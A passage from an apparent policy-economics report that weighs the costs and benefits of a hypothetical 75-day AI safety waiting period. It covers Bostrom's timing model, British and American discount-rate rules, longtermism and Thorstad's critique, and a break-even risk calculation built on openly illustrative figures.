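Both models also leave out the option of adopting AI a little later, though Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, and assumes that AI brings growth of 30 per cent a year once it runs. The pause raised welfare only if extra consumption lost value slowly and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the best case, it added 3.27 per cent to the value of the future.

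A planner who cares less about wealth gains less from a pause. This is likely because such a planner would switch the AI off after a few years anyway, which means a pause would remove little risk. A real government probably couldn't switch AI off and keep the wealth, so this result is weak evidence against the 75-day wait.

### Delay and people alive today

For someone who is 80 or has cancer, a few months may decide whether a cure comes in time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for arguing that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else, considers the interests of such people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people already alive, as the person-affecting view does, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

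Under the basic assumptions, people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that works as intended would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

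Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Roughly speaking, people should then keep waiting while another year would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying in that year. The best delays are as follows, where a yearly improvement of 10 per cent means the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Yearly improvement in safety | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
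|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the danger is great and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting is pointless. The eight-month delay in the table drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good and people discount later years by 3 per cent.

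Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study a nearly finished system, and then to slow again. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause at that point lasts between about four and 16 months in seven of eight scenarios. Tests also help, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it fails. Bostrom advises moving quickly until the capability exists and then being ready to pause. A 75-day wait imposed today would slow the stage he wants to hurry through, but the same wait applied to systems close to superintelligence would come at about the right time.

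These results depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which he uses to get 40 remaining years of life. But he also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8 per cent of humanity a year. Most people's risk is low now and rises later, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With an annual death rate of 0.9 per cent, about what people now alive will face over the next decade, the eight-month delay in the table becomes between nine and ten years. The correction matters less in the versions that discount later years.

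Even so, the argument seriously challenges the 75-day wait. If the wait delays superintelligence by four months, about 20 million people, or 0.25% of humanity, will die in the meantime. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the wait must cut the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.25 percentage points to break even for people now alive. The wait in the invented example cuts it by 0.04 points, about a sixth of what is needed. If superintelligence would have saved only one in ten of those people, the wait would more than break even, provided the disaster it guards against would kill everyone. Clinical trials don't remove this loss of life, because the wait delays them too. The loss is smaller if something other than AI, such as a shortage of hospitals, determines when patients get treatment.

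In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future people, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in return for living 1,000 years. He offers no survey evidence, but the point counts against any calculation that substitutes length of life for what people want. He adds that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

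Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar complaints. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. The comparison is imperfect, since no earlier generation had a credible way to end ageing. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people.

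Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best delay becomes shorter. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income, since an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few. A comfortable 40-year-old legislator may therefore lose much less by waiting than some of the people affected by the delay. But the argument assumes that the poor would get the new treatments promptly, and they waited years longer than the rich for many past medicines.

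### The value of faster science

Research brought benefits and dangers long before AI, so its record gives another way to judge what is lost by a delay. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the gains in income and health from science with the danger that it will soon let terrorists design deadlier viruses. The benefits are large. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

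If the new dangers from faster science can't end civilisation, they would have to raise the yearly death rate by roughly 0.15 percentage points to outweigh its benefits. That is about 12 million extra deaths a year at the world's present population. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the risks for months. Both groups expected far fewer deaths, so under this assumption the benefits of faster science easily exceed the harms.

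The answer is much less certain if a virus could end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the specialists are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, then in one version of the model society should not speed science up. Clancy is inclined to believe the superforecasters, and on their forecasts only an enormous value on the distant future would justify holding back.

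Clancy considers biological dangers but not risks from AI itself, so the 0.15 figure is not a threshold for an AI standard. The work does suggest that losing months of research would be a large loss even without superintelligence. It also raises the question of which advances come first. Faster progress in biology could be especially harmful if it brings new weapons before AI has helped to build defences against them, and a delay that slowed AI but not biology could have the same effect.

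### Whether the winners could pay

Suppose the 75-day wait costs today's customers and investors $10 billion and is worth $15 billion to people living in 2080. The wait would pass a cost-benefit analysis because the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be $5 billion ahead, whether or not they ever pay. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed this rule, the potential compensation test, in 1939. Its purpose is to separate whether a measure creates more than it destroys from who ought to have the money.

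Within one generation this is a reasonable division of labour. If a new airport benefits travellers and harms its neighbours, a government can tax tickets and pay for double glazing in the neighbours' homes. When it chooses not to, defenders of the test say that the neighbours will benefit from some other project, and that most people gain overall across many projects.

Neither defence works well across generations. People in 2080 can't send money back, so the test's hypothetical compensation is impossible. The losses don't even out either, because the earlier generation bears them in every project of this kind. A defender can reply that people today inherited vaccines and sewers from ancestors whom they never repaid, and that passing on a similar benefit is fair. That is a good argument for making some sacrifice, but it doesn't show how large the sacrifice should be, and it relies on fairness,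 which the test was supposed to leave aside.

A generation that skips the delay required by safety standards could put the savings in a fund for the future people it endangers. The fund might compensate them for a damaged health system, if governments in between didn't spend the money, but it couldn't compensate anyone for extinction. When a disaster would leave no one to compensate, a calculation that total benefits exceed total costs gives no reason to think that fair compensation was possible.

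### Making richer descendants pay

If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 50 years will be 2.7 times as rich as people today. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, losing a dollar will hurt them only 37 per cent as much as it hurts people today. If each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, it will hurt them only 14 per cent as much. Having today's population pay for their safety is therefore a transfer from poorer people to richer ones, and fairness seems to require that later generations bear at least part of the cost.

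The argument that later generations should pay because they will be richer is strongest if AI goes well, since people may then be far richer than 2 per cent growth would make them, and weakest in the futures the standard exists to prevent, where survivors may be poorer than we are. Even if people are richer on average in 2080, the poor may still have less than a middle-class American has today. Fairness also depends on who causes the danger. If a factory poisons a rich man's well, most people think the factory should pay for the clean-up. To the extent that developers and their customers create the danger, they have a weaker claim to make their descendants pay for reducing it.

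Public borrowing is the usual way to pass costs to future generations. A government could pay for test centres and compensation with 50-year bonds, which later taxpayers would repay. The engineers and computers would still have to come from today's economy. Borrowing shifts the burden only if people now consume more than they otherwise would and leave less behind in factories, roads and savings, or if the country borrows from abroad. Future people would then inherit a smaller economy but a safer world. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome defends a similar scheme for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, under which no generation makes a sacrifice overall. He grants that it is unjust for victims to pay polluters to stop, but would prefer this to no action.

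Debt suits catastrophic risk in one respect, because if the disaster happens anyway and kills everyone, nobody has to repay. The cost therefore falls only on people who live to enjoy the benefit. Debt is a poor fit in other respects, since one country's taxpayers would repay a debt that protected the whole world, and much of the interest would fall on people in the next decade or two, who may be little richer than we are. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that governments already leave large debts to later generations to fund present consumption. A legislator who wanted to borrow to fund the wait would have to explain why this debt deserves priority over the others.

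### Helping people who lose now

The people who lose from a standard don't all have an equal claim to help. Investors in AI companies knew that regulation was possible and could spread their money across other investments. Smaller developers have a better case, since a fixed testing bill takes a larger share of their budgets, and a publicly funded test centre would reduce their costs without weakening the tests. For customers, a government could require developers to keep older models on sale at existing prices until they release the next ones.

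Patients need the most attention, and changing the standard would help them more than paying them afterwards. Medical researchers could start using a new model on the first day of the 75-day wait. That would need safeguards, because a model that can design a drug may also be able to design a pathogen. A regulator could end the wait early if a model passes demanding tests that its developer didn't choose. Governments could also pay for more trial sites and quicker reviews of new drugs. If these measures brought treatments forward by four months, they would cancel the delay for many of the patients the wait affects.

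Some patients who would have lived without the delay would still die. Nobody could identify them, even afterwards, so no scheme could compensate their families specifically. Money for malaria nets or ambulances might save as many people, but they would be different people. An analyst should therefore report the expected deaths from delay on a separate line, next to the deaths the standard is expected to prevent.

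## Choosing the time horizon and the discount rate

The costs of the 75-day wait begin immediately, while many of its benefits may arrive decades later. An analyst therefore has to decide how long the effects of the wait last, how far ahead to count them, and how much less weight to give later effects. These questions need different kinds of answer, though they are easy to confuse.

How long the effects last is a matter of fact. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would otherwise kill everyone in 2035. If the wait for testing only postpones this by four months, everyone gains four months of life. If testing exposes the fault and developers fix it for good, the benefit lasts as long as humanity does.

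Analysts must choose how far ahead to count a rule's effects. A ten-year limit would include most of the cost of delayed products but exclude every disaster after the tenth year. Under American guidance, agencies should look far enough ahead to cover all the important effects of a rule. This is sensible, but agencies must still decide how far that is.

The discount rate determines how much weight the analysis gives to effects within the time horizon. A high rate can also act as an unstated time limit. At 7 per cent a year, an effect a century away counts for about a thousandth of the same effect today, so extending the analysis from 100 years to 200 hardly changes the total.

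### The Ramsey rule

Many governments derive their discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who published the underlying theory in 1928. Take a benefit that gives society one extra dollar to spend *t* years from now. Three adjustments convert it into today's money:

1. Society may care less about well-being simply because it comes later. This is called pure time preference. At a rate of *δ* a year, it multiplies the benefit by *e*^(−*δt*).
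2. A catastrophe may wipe out the benefit before it arrives. If the chance of this is *L* a year, the benefit survives with probability *e*^(−*Lt*).
3. People will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. If consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each 1 per cent rise in it lowers the satisfaction from an extra dollar by *μ* per cent, this multiplies the benefit by *e*^(−*μgt*).

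Multiplying the three factors gives *e*^(−(*δ* + *L* + *μg*)*t*), so the discount rate is

*r* = *δ* + *L* + *μg*

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials published in February, used 0.5 per cent for *δ*, 1 per cent for *L*, 1 for *μ* and 2 per cent for *g*. This gives a rate of 0.5 + 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.5 per cent. These figures exclude inflation.

The same guidance discounted effects on health and life at 1.5 per cent, leaving out the 2 per cent for growth, because a year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Analysts can reach the same result by raising the money value of a life by 2 per cent a year and discounting it at 3.5 per cent. They should not combine that annual rise with the 1.5 per cent rate, because that would count income growth twice.

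This matters a great deal if AI speeds up growth. At 10 per cent growth a year, the formula gives a discount rate of 11.5 per cent, and $1 billion in a century is worth less than $20,000 today. But if the value of a life rises as fast as income, growth cancels out and the rate for lives stays at 1.5 per cent. An analyst who assumes an AI boom when choosing the discount rate, but not when valuing lives, can make almost any later disaster look trivial.

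### British practice and the 2026 review

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British government's manual for judging proposals, covers new regulations as well as public spending. According to HM Treasury, it has used a discount rate based on social time preference since 2003. Before that, it used the return that money would have earned in the private sector, known as the social opportunity cost. Under the schedule in force until October 2026, the rate was 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75, and 2.5 per cent after that. Since 2018, officials have also had to stop adding up discounted values after 125 years.

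In December 2025, the Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review these rules, partly because of concern that the rules undervalued investments that would transform a region or an industry. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended a rate of 3 per cent for the first 30 years. Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent, raised *μ* to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 per cent because the possibility of a severe slump gives society a reason to save. The formula then gives 1.875 per cent, which they rounded to 2 per cent after comparing it with government bond yields, other countries' guidance and a survey. Finally, they added 1 per cent for the risk of an average project.

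That last 1 per cent is still called *L*, but it now allows for the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom.

Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for projects that do the opposite. Their "social insurance" category covers measures against severe dangers to society as a whole, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects, *L* is −0.5 per cent, and the rate starts at 1.5 per cent instead of 3. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate.

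There is a good case for treating the 75-day wait this way if it mainly prevents AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on hospitals and power grids. The case is weaker if the danger is extinction, because there would be no impoverished survivors to whom an extra dollar was especially valuable. Freeman and Groom also warn against relying on any standard rate for a measure that might change the growth of the whole economy, and a rule on how fast AI companies may build stronger models could plausibly be such a measure. They want analysts to model the effects of these measures on people's welfare directly.

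The Treasury adopted the 3 per cent rate in the October 2026 Budget. It accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026). Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September that the purpose was to assess transport, housing and social infrastructure more fairly. The new rate would also affect a British analysis of the wait, though nobody in the government presented it as a change for AI policy.

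### American practice

The American rules on discount rates have moved back and forth. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guide to regulatory analysis, called for agencies to report results at both 7 and 3 per cent. The 7 per cent rate, roughly what private investments earned before tax, was meant for rules that displace investment. The 3 per cent rate, based on the return on long-term government debt, was meant for rules that mainly affect what people can spend. If a rule had important effects on later generations, an agency could add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

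The 2023 revision recalculated the rate based on government debt, using newer, lower interest rates, and arrived at 2 per cent, falling gradually for effects in the distant future. It dropped the 7 per cent rate, and agencies were to adjust for lost investment separately by estimating how much consumption people would eventually lose. The return to the 2003 text in February 2025 restored both older rates.

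The 2023 treatment of investment was better suited to a rule like the 75-day wait. The wait would reduce the return on AI companies' data centres and research, which is a real cost. But accounting for that cost with a 7 per cent discount rate also reduces the value given to lives saved decades later, even though a company's lower earnings in 2027 don't make those lives less valuable.

### What the rates do to a billion dollars

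| Discounting rule | $1 billion in 30 years | $1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | $131 million | $1 million |
| US, 3% | $412 million | $52 million |
| US, 2% throughout | $552 million | $138 million |
| UK schedule until October 2026 | $356 million | $51 million |
| The same schedule without pure time preference | $412 million | $77 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | $412 million | $78 million |
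| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | $640 million | $339 million |

The British figure for 100 years comes from dividing $1 billion by 1.035 thirty times, by 1.03 forty-five times and by 1.025 twenty-five times. Over a century, the old British schedule gave almost the same answer as a constant 3 per cent, although it began above that rate. The range in the last column is much wider. An American agency that uses 7 per cent would spend at most $1 million now to prevent the loss, while a British department using the social insurance rate could justify spending $339 million.

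The choice of discount rate matters less for dangers in the near future. The 75-day wait in the earlier example was worth $136 billion to Americans before discounting. If the deaths it prevents would otherwise occur in 15 years, and the value of a life does not rise in the meantime, the value falls to $87 billion at 3 per cent and $49 billion at 7 per cent. The lower rate gives a result 1.8 times as large, compared with 45 times for deaths a century away. Since most forecasts of AI catastrophe concern the next few decades, errors in estimating how much risk the wait removes will probably matter more than the discount rate.

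### Why the rate falls with time

The main argument for a falling discount rate is that nobody knows the correct one. Suppose the correct rate is constant and equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 per cent and less than 1 cent at 5 per cent. The average is about 19 cents, which is what a constant rate of 1.7 per cent would give. For a dollar next year, the same averaging gives a rate of almost 3 per cent.

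The economist Martin Weitzman popularized this argument in the 1990s. It depends on averaging the present values rather than the rates. At longer horizons, the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result approaches what the lowest plausible rate would give.

The argument requires persistent uncertainty. If the rate varies each year around a known average, the good and bad years largely cancel and the long-run rate barely falls. Freeman and Groom tested this with records of British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found too little persistence to justify much of a fall. Uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into a different pattern of growth did justify one. They put the total fall at 0.75 percentage points over a century, slightly less than the old schedule allowed. AI may well make the uncertainty larger than two centuries of British data suggest,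 since respectable forecasts now include both explosive growth and collapse.

Falling discount rates can lead a government to cancel a plan it had approved, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a government plans to spend $100 in 30 years to gain $260 thirty years after that. Under the old British schedule, today's officials discount the interval between the two dates at 3 per cent, so the benefit has to exceed $243 and the plan passes. In 30 years, their successors will discount the same interval at 3.5 per cent, so they will need $281 and will cancel the plan. Defenders reply that successors will have learned which growth path the economy is on, and should change the plan in light of it. That reply works when they have learned something, but not when a government simply restarts the schedule every year.

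### The dispute over pure time preference

Discounting for growth is relatively uncontroversial because it depends on how much people will need the money, whereas pure time preference depends only on the date. With a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as 1.6 deaths a century from now, or about 147 deaths a thousand years from now.

Ramsey thought it indefensible to give people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen later imagined a 21-year-old who learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert. The two thousand years in between do not make her death less important. In 2006, a government review of climate economics led by Nicholas Stern reached a similar view and set the rate of pure time preference at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to account for the chance of extinction.

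One of the two main replies to Stern came from William Nordhaus, who argued that a discount rate should match the returns people can get on investments. If investments earn 4 per cent and a climate measure earns 2 per cent, later generations would be better off if we invested the money instead and left them the proceeds. This is a serious point about small, reversible losses, but it doesn't extend to extinction, which no fund could make up for.

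Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's numbers imply a very high saving rate. In a simple economy where investments earn 4 per cent and *μ* is 1, the best policy is to consume a share of each year's income equal to *δ* divided by 4 per cent. With *δ* at 0.1 per cent, people would live on 2.5 per cent of their income and save the rest. Almost nobody thinks the present generation owes that much to its richer descendants. However, we can avoid this conclusion without pure time preference, since raising *μ* to 2 cuts the saving rate to 49 per cent, and allowing for technical progress can lower it further.

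Kenneth Arrow defended some time preference by arguing that people may care more about themselves and those close to them. Most moral traditions allow this, but it doesn't justify discounting people's welfare by a constant percentage each year. Somebody born in 2500 is as much a stranger to us as somebody born in 2400, yet a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent a year makes the later person count for about 40 per cent less.

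In Britain, HM Treasury tried to accommodate both sides by telling officials to repeat any analysis that looked more than 50 years ahead with *δ* set to zero and to explain the difference. Freeman and Groom recommend ending this test, keeping a single rate, and publishing the undiscounted gains and losses for each period so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. That would help a legislator considering the 75-day wait see, before any discounting, that a precaution costs today's customers $10 billion and protects people in 2080. But if the single rate includes 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, the main result still gives future people's welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

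Pure time preference is hotly disputed, but over a century it makes less difference than the intensity of the dispute would lead one to expect. Dropping it raises the present value of $1 billion a century from now from $51 million to $77 million. The difference would be enormous over a thousand years.

### A risk of catastrophe inside the discount rate

The Treasury's old *L* is an odd number to use in an analysis of AI safety, because the safety standard being assessed may change it. *L* covered natural disasters and other disruptions, along with a small allowance for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with national income. The Treasury never meant it as the chance that humanity would die out, which at 1 per cent a year would come to 63 per cent over the next hundred years. Freeman and Groom complain that *L* mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence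 in unspecified amounts.

An analyst who uses the same *L* with and without the wait assumes that waiting does not change the chance of reaching any future year. This leaves out the effect that supporters of the wait care about most. A standard that permanently lowered *L* from 1 to 0.9 per cent would raise the present value of everything a century away by about 10 per cent. A one-off precaution would normally do much less, because it removes some risk now but leaves later years as dangerous as before.

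The cleaner method is to take extinction risk out of the discount rate and include the chance of survival in the benefits. If humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving to 2076 without the wait and a 95.04 per cent chance with it, the analyst multiplies the value of everything that happens in 2076 by 0.95 in the first case and 0.9504 in the second. The analyst then discounts both results for growth and, if the rules require it, for pure time preference. Keeping extinction risk in *L* as well would count the same risk twice.

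The possibility of disaster can raise or lower the discount rate. A later benefit should count for less if a disaster would destroy it or leave nobody to enjoy it. It should count for more if the disaster would leave people poor and in need of it, which is why Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 per cent from the rate for rare disasters. An analyst therefore has to specify whether there would be survivors before saying whether a more dangerous future justifies a higher or lower rate.

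### Ozone and nuclear waste

Governments have used long time horizons before. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed rules to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals stay in the air for decades, and skin cancer can take decades more to develop, so a short analysis would have missed most of the harm. The agency projected cancers in people already alive and in people born by 2075, covering the youngest until 2165.

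Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reviews the figures for the international agreement to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, which was expected to prevent more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The EPA put the benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. Because the benefits were about 170 times the costs, they would probably have exceeded the costs over a much shorter horizon too. The agency could also project the harm from measurements of chemistry and sunlight, whereas nobody has comparable measurements for how a 75-day wait would affect people born in 2075.

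The EPA looked much further ahead when it set a radiation limit for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned site for America's nuclear waste. In 2001, it required the site to keep a nearby resident's yearly dose below 15 millirem, a small fraction of natural background radiation, for 10,000 years. But Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found that the greatest danger might come much later and that the geology was stable enough to assess the site over about a million years. In 2004, a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff because it conflicted with that advice.

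In 2008, the EPA extended the standard to a million years, with a looser limit of 100 millirem after the first 10,000 years. The site never opened. The court had enforced a particular statute and had not required regulators in general to plan a million years ahead, so the case gives little legal support for a similar horizon for AI.

The EPA's nuclear waste rule shows how a government can protect people in the distant future without discounting harm to them. The rule sets a maximum radiation dose for each period. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $10¹²⁸ of damage in 10,000 years would be worth less than 50 cents today, so a cost-benefit analysis using that rate could not justify a thicker waste container to prevent it. An AI standard could likewise limit the chance of catastrophe in any year, and analysts could compare the costs of different ways to meet the limit. Somebody would still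 have to decide how strict the limit should be.

### Whether the size of the future settles the matter

Some philosophers think that discounting and horizons of a century or two leave out nearly everything at stake. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, and that those effects are much larger than any in the near term.

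Greaves and MacAskill begin their argument with the possible number of future lives. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, there will be 10^14 future lives. The number could be far greater if people settle other planets or if digital minds count as lives. They use 10^24 as their main estimate, 10^18 as a low one, and 10^14 for readers who want to set aside space settlement and digital minds.

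They then suppose that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by 1 in a trillion. That $100 would save 100 lives on average even if there were only 10^14 future lives, and a trillion lives under the main estimate. The same $100 spent on malaria nets might save a fortieth of a life.

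The calculation gives full weight to people who would exist only if catastrophe is avoided, and assumes no pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill add that AI could determine how well later people live, which might matter greatly even to someone who sees no value in creating more of them. Pure time preference would defeat the argument, because at 0.5 per cent a year even an endless future of constant well-being counts for only as much as 200 undiscounted years.

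David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of longtermism, accepts much of this framework and questions the size of the result. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which each century that humanity survives is worth *v* and every century has the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

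*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long.

Suppose a precaution removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value and the expected value of later centuries, which together are worth *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the risk *r*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century's value, and removing all of it is worth one century's value.

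This result is surprising for people who call for AI safety because they think the danger is high. A greater danger means there is more risk to remove now, but if the same danger returns every century, there is also less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Mathematically, a constant risk works like a constant discount rate, and a risk of 20 per cent a century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22 per cent a year.

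Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one increases the gain, but perhaps not by enough. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. With a 20 per cent risk, that is five times as large as before, but still far below a trillion lives for $100.

The longtermist argument still works if the risk falls over time. Many people who worry about AI believe that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. The table applies Thorstad's model to the wait, assuming that the wait's reduction of 0.04 percentage points applies to the risk of extinction this century. It gives the value in years of human life, each worth as much as an average year in the model.

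| Risk of extinction | Value of removing 0.04 points this century |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 73 days |
| 2% in every century | 2 years |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 5.5 years |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 40 years |
| 20% this century, then one in a million | 40,000 years |

Even the smallest value is equivalent to 73 days of life for the whole of humanity, so a defender of the wait can claim an important benefit without assuming an astronomical future. But the value in the last row is about 200,000 times that in the first, and the two differ only in what happens after this century.

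The largest estimates of future benefits depend on extinction risk falling very low and staying there. Even a risk of one in a million per century leaves humanity less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving a billion years. Longtermists suggest that settlements on other planets would prevent any single disaster from killing everyone, or that wise use of advanced AI would keep later dangers under control. Thorstad doubts that space settlement will come soon enough to end the present danger, or that it would protect against the worst risks, such as a hostile AI that can follow people to other planets. Nobody has good evidence about extinction risk in the year 3000, so both positions rest on fairly speculative forecasts.

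Uncertainty helps the longtermist's case in the same way that it lowers long-run discount rates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The average value of the wait is then about four years, 20 times what it would be if the risk were certain to stay high. Thorstad's model therefore doesn't refute Greaves and MacAskill, but it does mean they must defend both a probability that the danger will pass and an estimate of how many people could live afterwards.

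## Testing the result when the probabilities are unreliable

Nobody has measured how much risk a 75-day wait would remove, and the 0.04 percentage points used so far are invented. Analysts can avoid relying on such a figure by using break-even analysis. They work out how much the wait would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe for its benefits to equal its costs, and then ask whether it is likely to achieve at least that much.

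American agencies use break-even analysis for benefits they can't measure. Circular A-4 instructs them to work out how small those benefits could be before a rule stopped being worth its cost. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) discusses a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, whose measured benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The Department of Transportation adopted it anyway, partly because the victims include very young children, and the driver is sometimes the child's own parent. The department never did a formal break-even analysis, which would have tested whether sparing families that grief, together with benefits such as easier parking, was worth the shortfall.

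### One 75-day wait in the United States

The inputs here are illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it.

1. At $10 million for each of 340 million people, preventing everyone's death is worth $3.4 quadrillion. Each 0.01 percentage point off the chance of it is therefore worth $340 billion.
2. Suppose AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly growth of a $31 trillion economy, and the wait delays all of that extra growth by 75 days. Output is then lower by 1 per cent × 75/365 × $31 trillion, or about $64 billion a year.
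3. If the gap lasts for 20 years, it costs about $0.95 trillion at a discount rate of 3 per cent.
4. Dividing $0.95 trillion by $3.4 quadrillion gives a break-even risk reduction of about 0.028 percentage points, or one chance in 3,600.

That is equivalent to saving about 95,000 American lives on average. The invented 0.04-point reduction in risk would be enough if the disaster killed everyone. If it killed only a tenth of Americans, waiting would have to reduce the risk by ten times as much to break even, and 0.04 points would be far too little.

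| Assumption changed | Cost | Break-even, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.95 trillion | 0.028 |
| Costs discounted at 7% | $0.67 trillion | 0.020 |
| AI adds half a point to growth | $0.47 trillion | 0.014 |
| AI adds 3 points to growth | $2.8 trillion | 0.084 |
| The economy never makes up the lost output | $2.1 trillion | 0.062 |
| Delayed medicine would have prevented 1 in 100 deaths | $1.0 trillion | 0.030 |
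| Delayed medicine would have prevented 1 in 10 deaths | $1.6 trillion | 0.046 |
| The disaster would kill a tenth of Americans | $0.95 trillion | 0.28 |

The 7 per cent rate makes the wait look better only because the calculation discounts the costs but not the deaths, which it values as if they would happen now. If the disaster would come in 15 years, and the value of a life didn't rise in the meantime, discounting both raises the break-even figure to 0.043 points at 3 per cent and 0.055 points at 7 per cent.

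The medical rows are based on an assumed 3 million or so American deaths a year, or roughly 616,000 in 75 days. If new treatments would have saved one in ten of these people, the delay results in about 62,000 additional deaths.

When only some developers take part, the wait has to cut a larger share of the risk they create. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 2 per cent. If every developer is covered, removing 0.028 percentage points means cutting the risk by 1.4 per cent. If the covered developers create only half the risk, the wait has to cut their half by 2.8 per cent. If the wait also adds 0.01 percentage points by helping a less careful rival, the required cut rises to 3.8 per cent, or 7.6 per cent if the covered developers create only a quarter of the risk. Customers lose less under partial participation because they can buy from developers outside the standard, but the wait does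 nothing to make those developers safer.

The break-even figure would be lower if the calculation counted foreigners, later generations, or harms such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It would also be lower if the calculation allowed for research that continues with older models, because the wait would then delay less than 75 days' worth of growth. Including the cost of testing and the effects of weaker competition would raise it. The figures cover only one wait. If developers waited before using each of five successive models, the cost would be about five times as high, and the waits together would have to remove about 0.14 points to break even.

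The calculation also leaves out the value of keeping options open. Waiting preserves options because a legislature can end the wait if it turns out to be pointless, whereas extinction is irreversible. Winter and colleagues wanted federal guidance to cover in much more detail how agencies should value such options, and to make clear that agencies should count even very unlikely catastrophes.

### Judging whether the wait does enough

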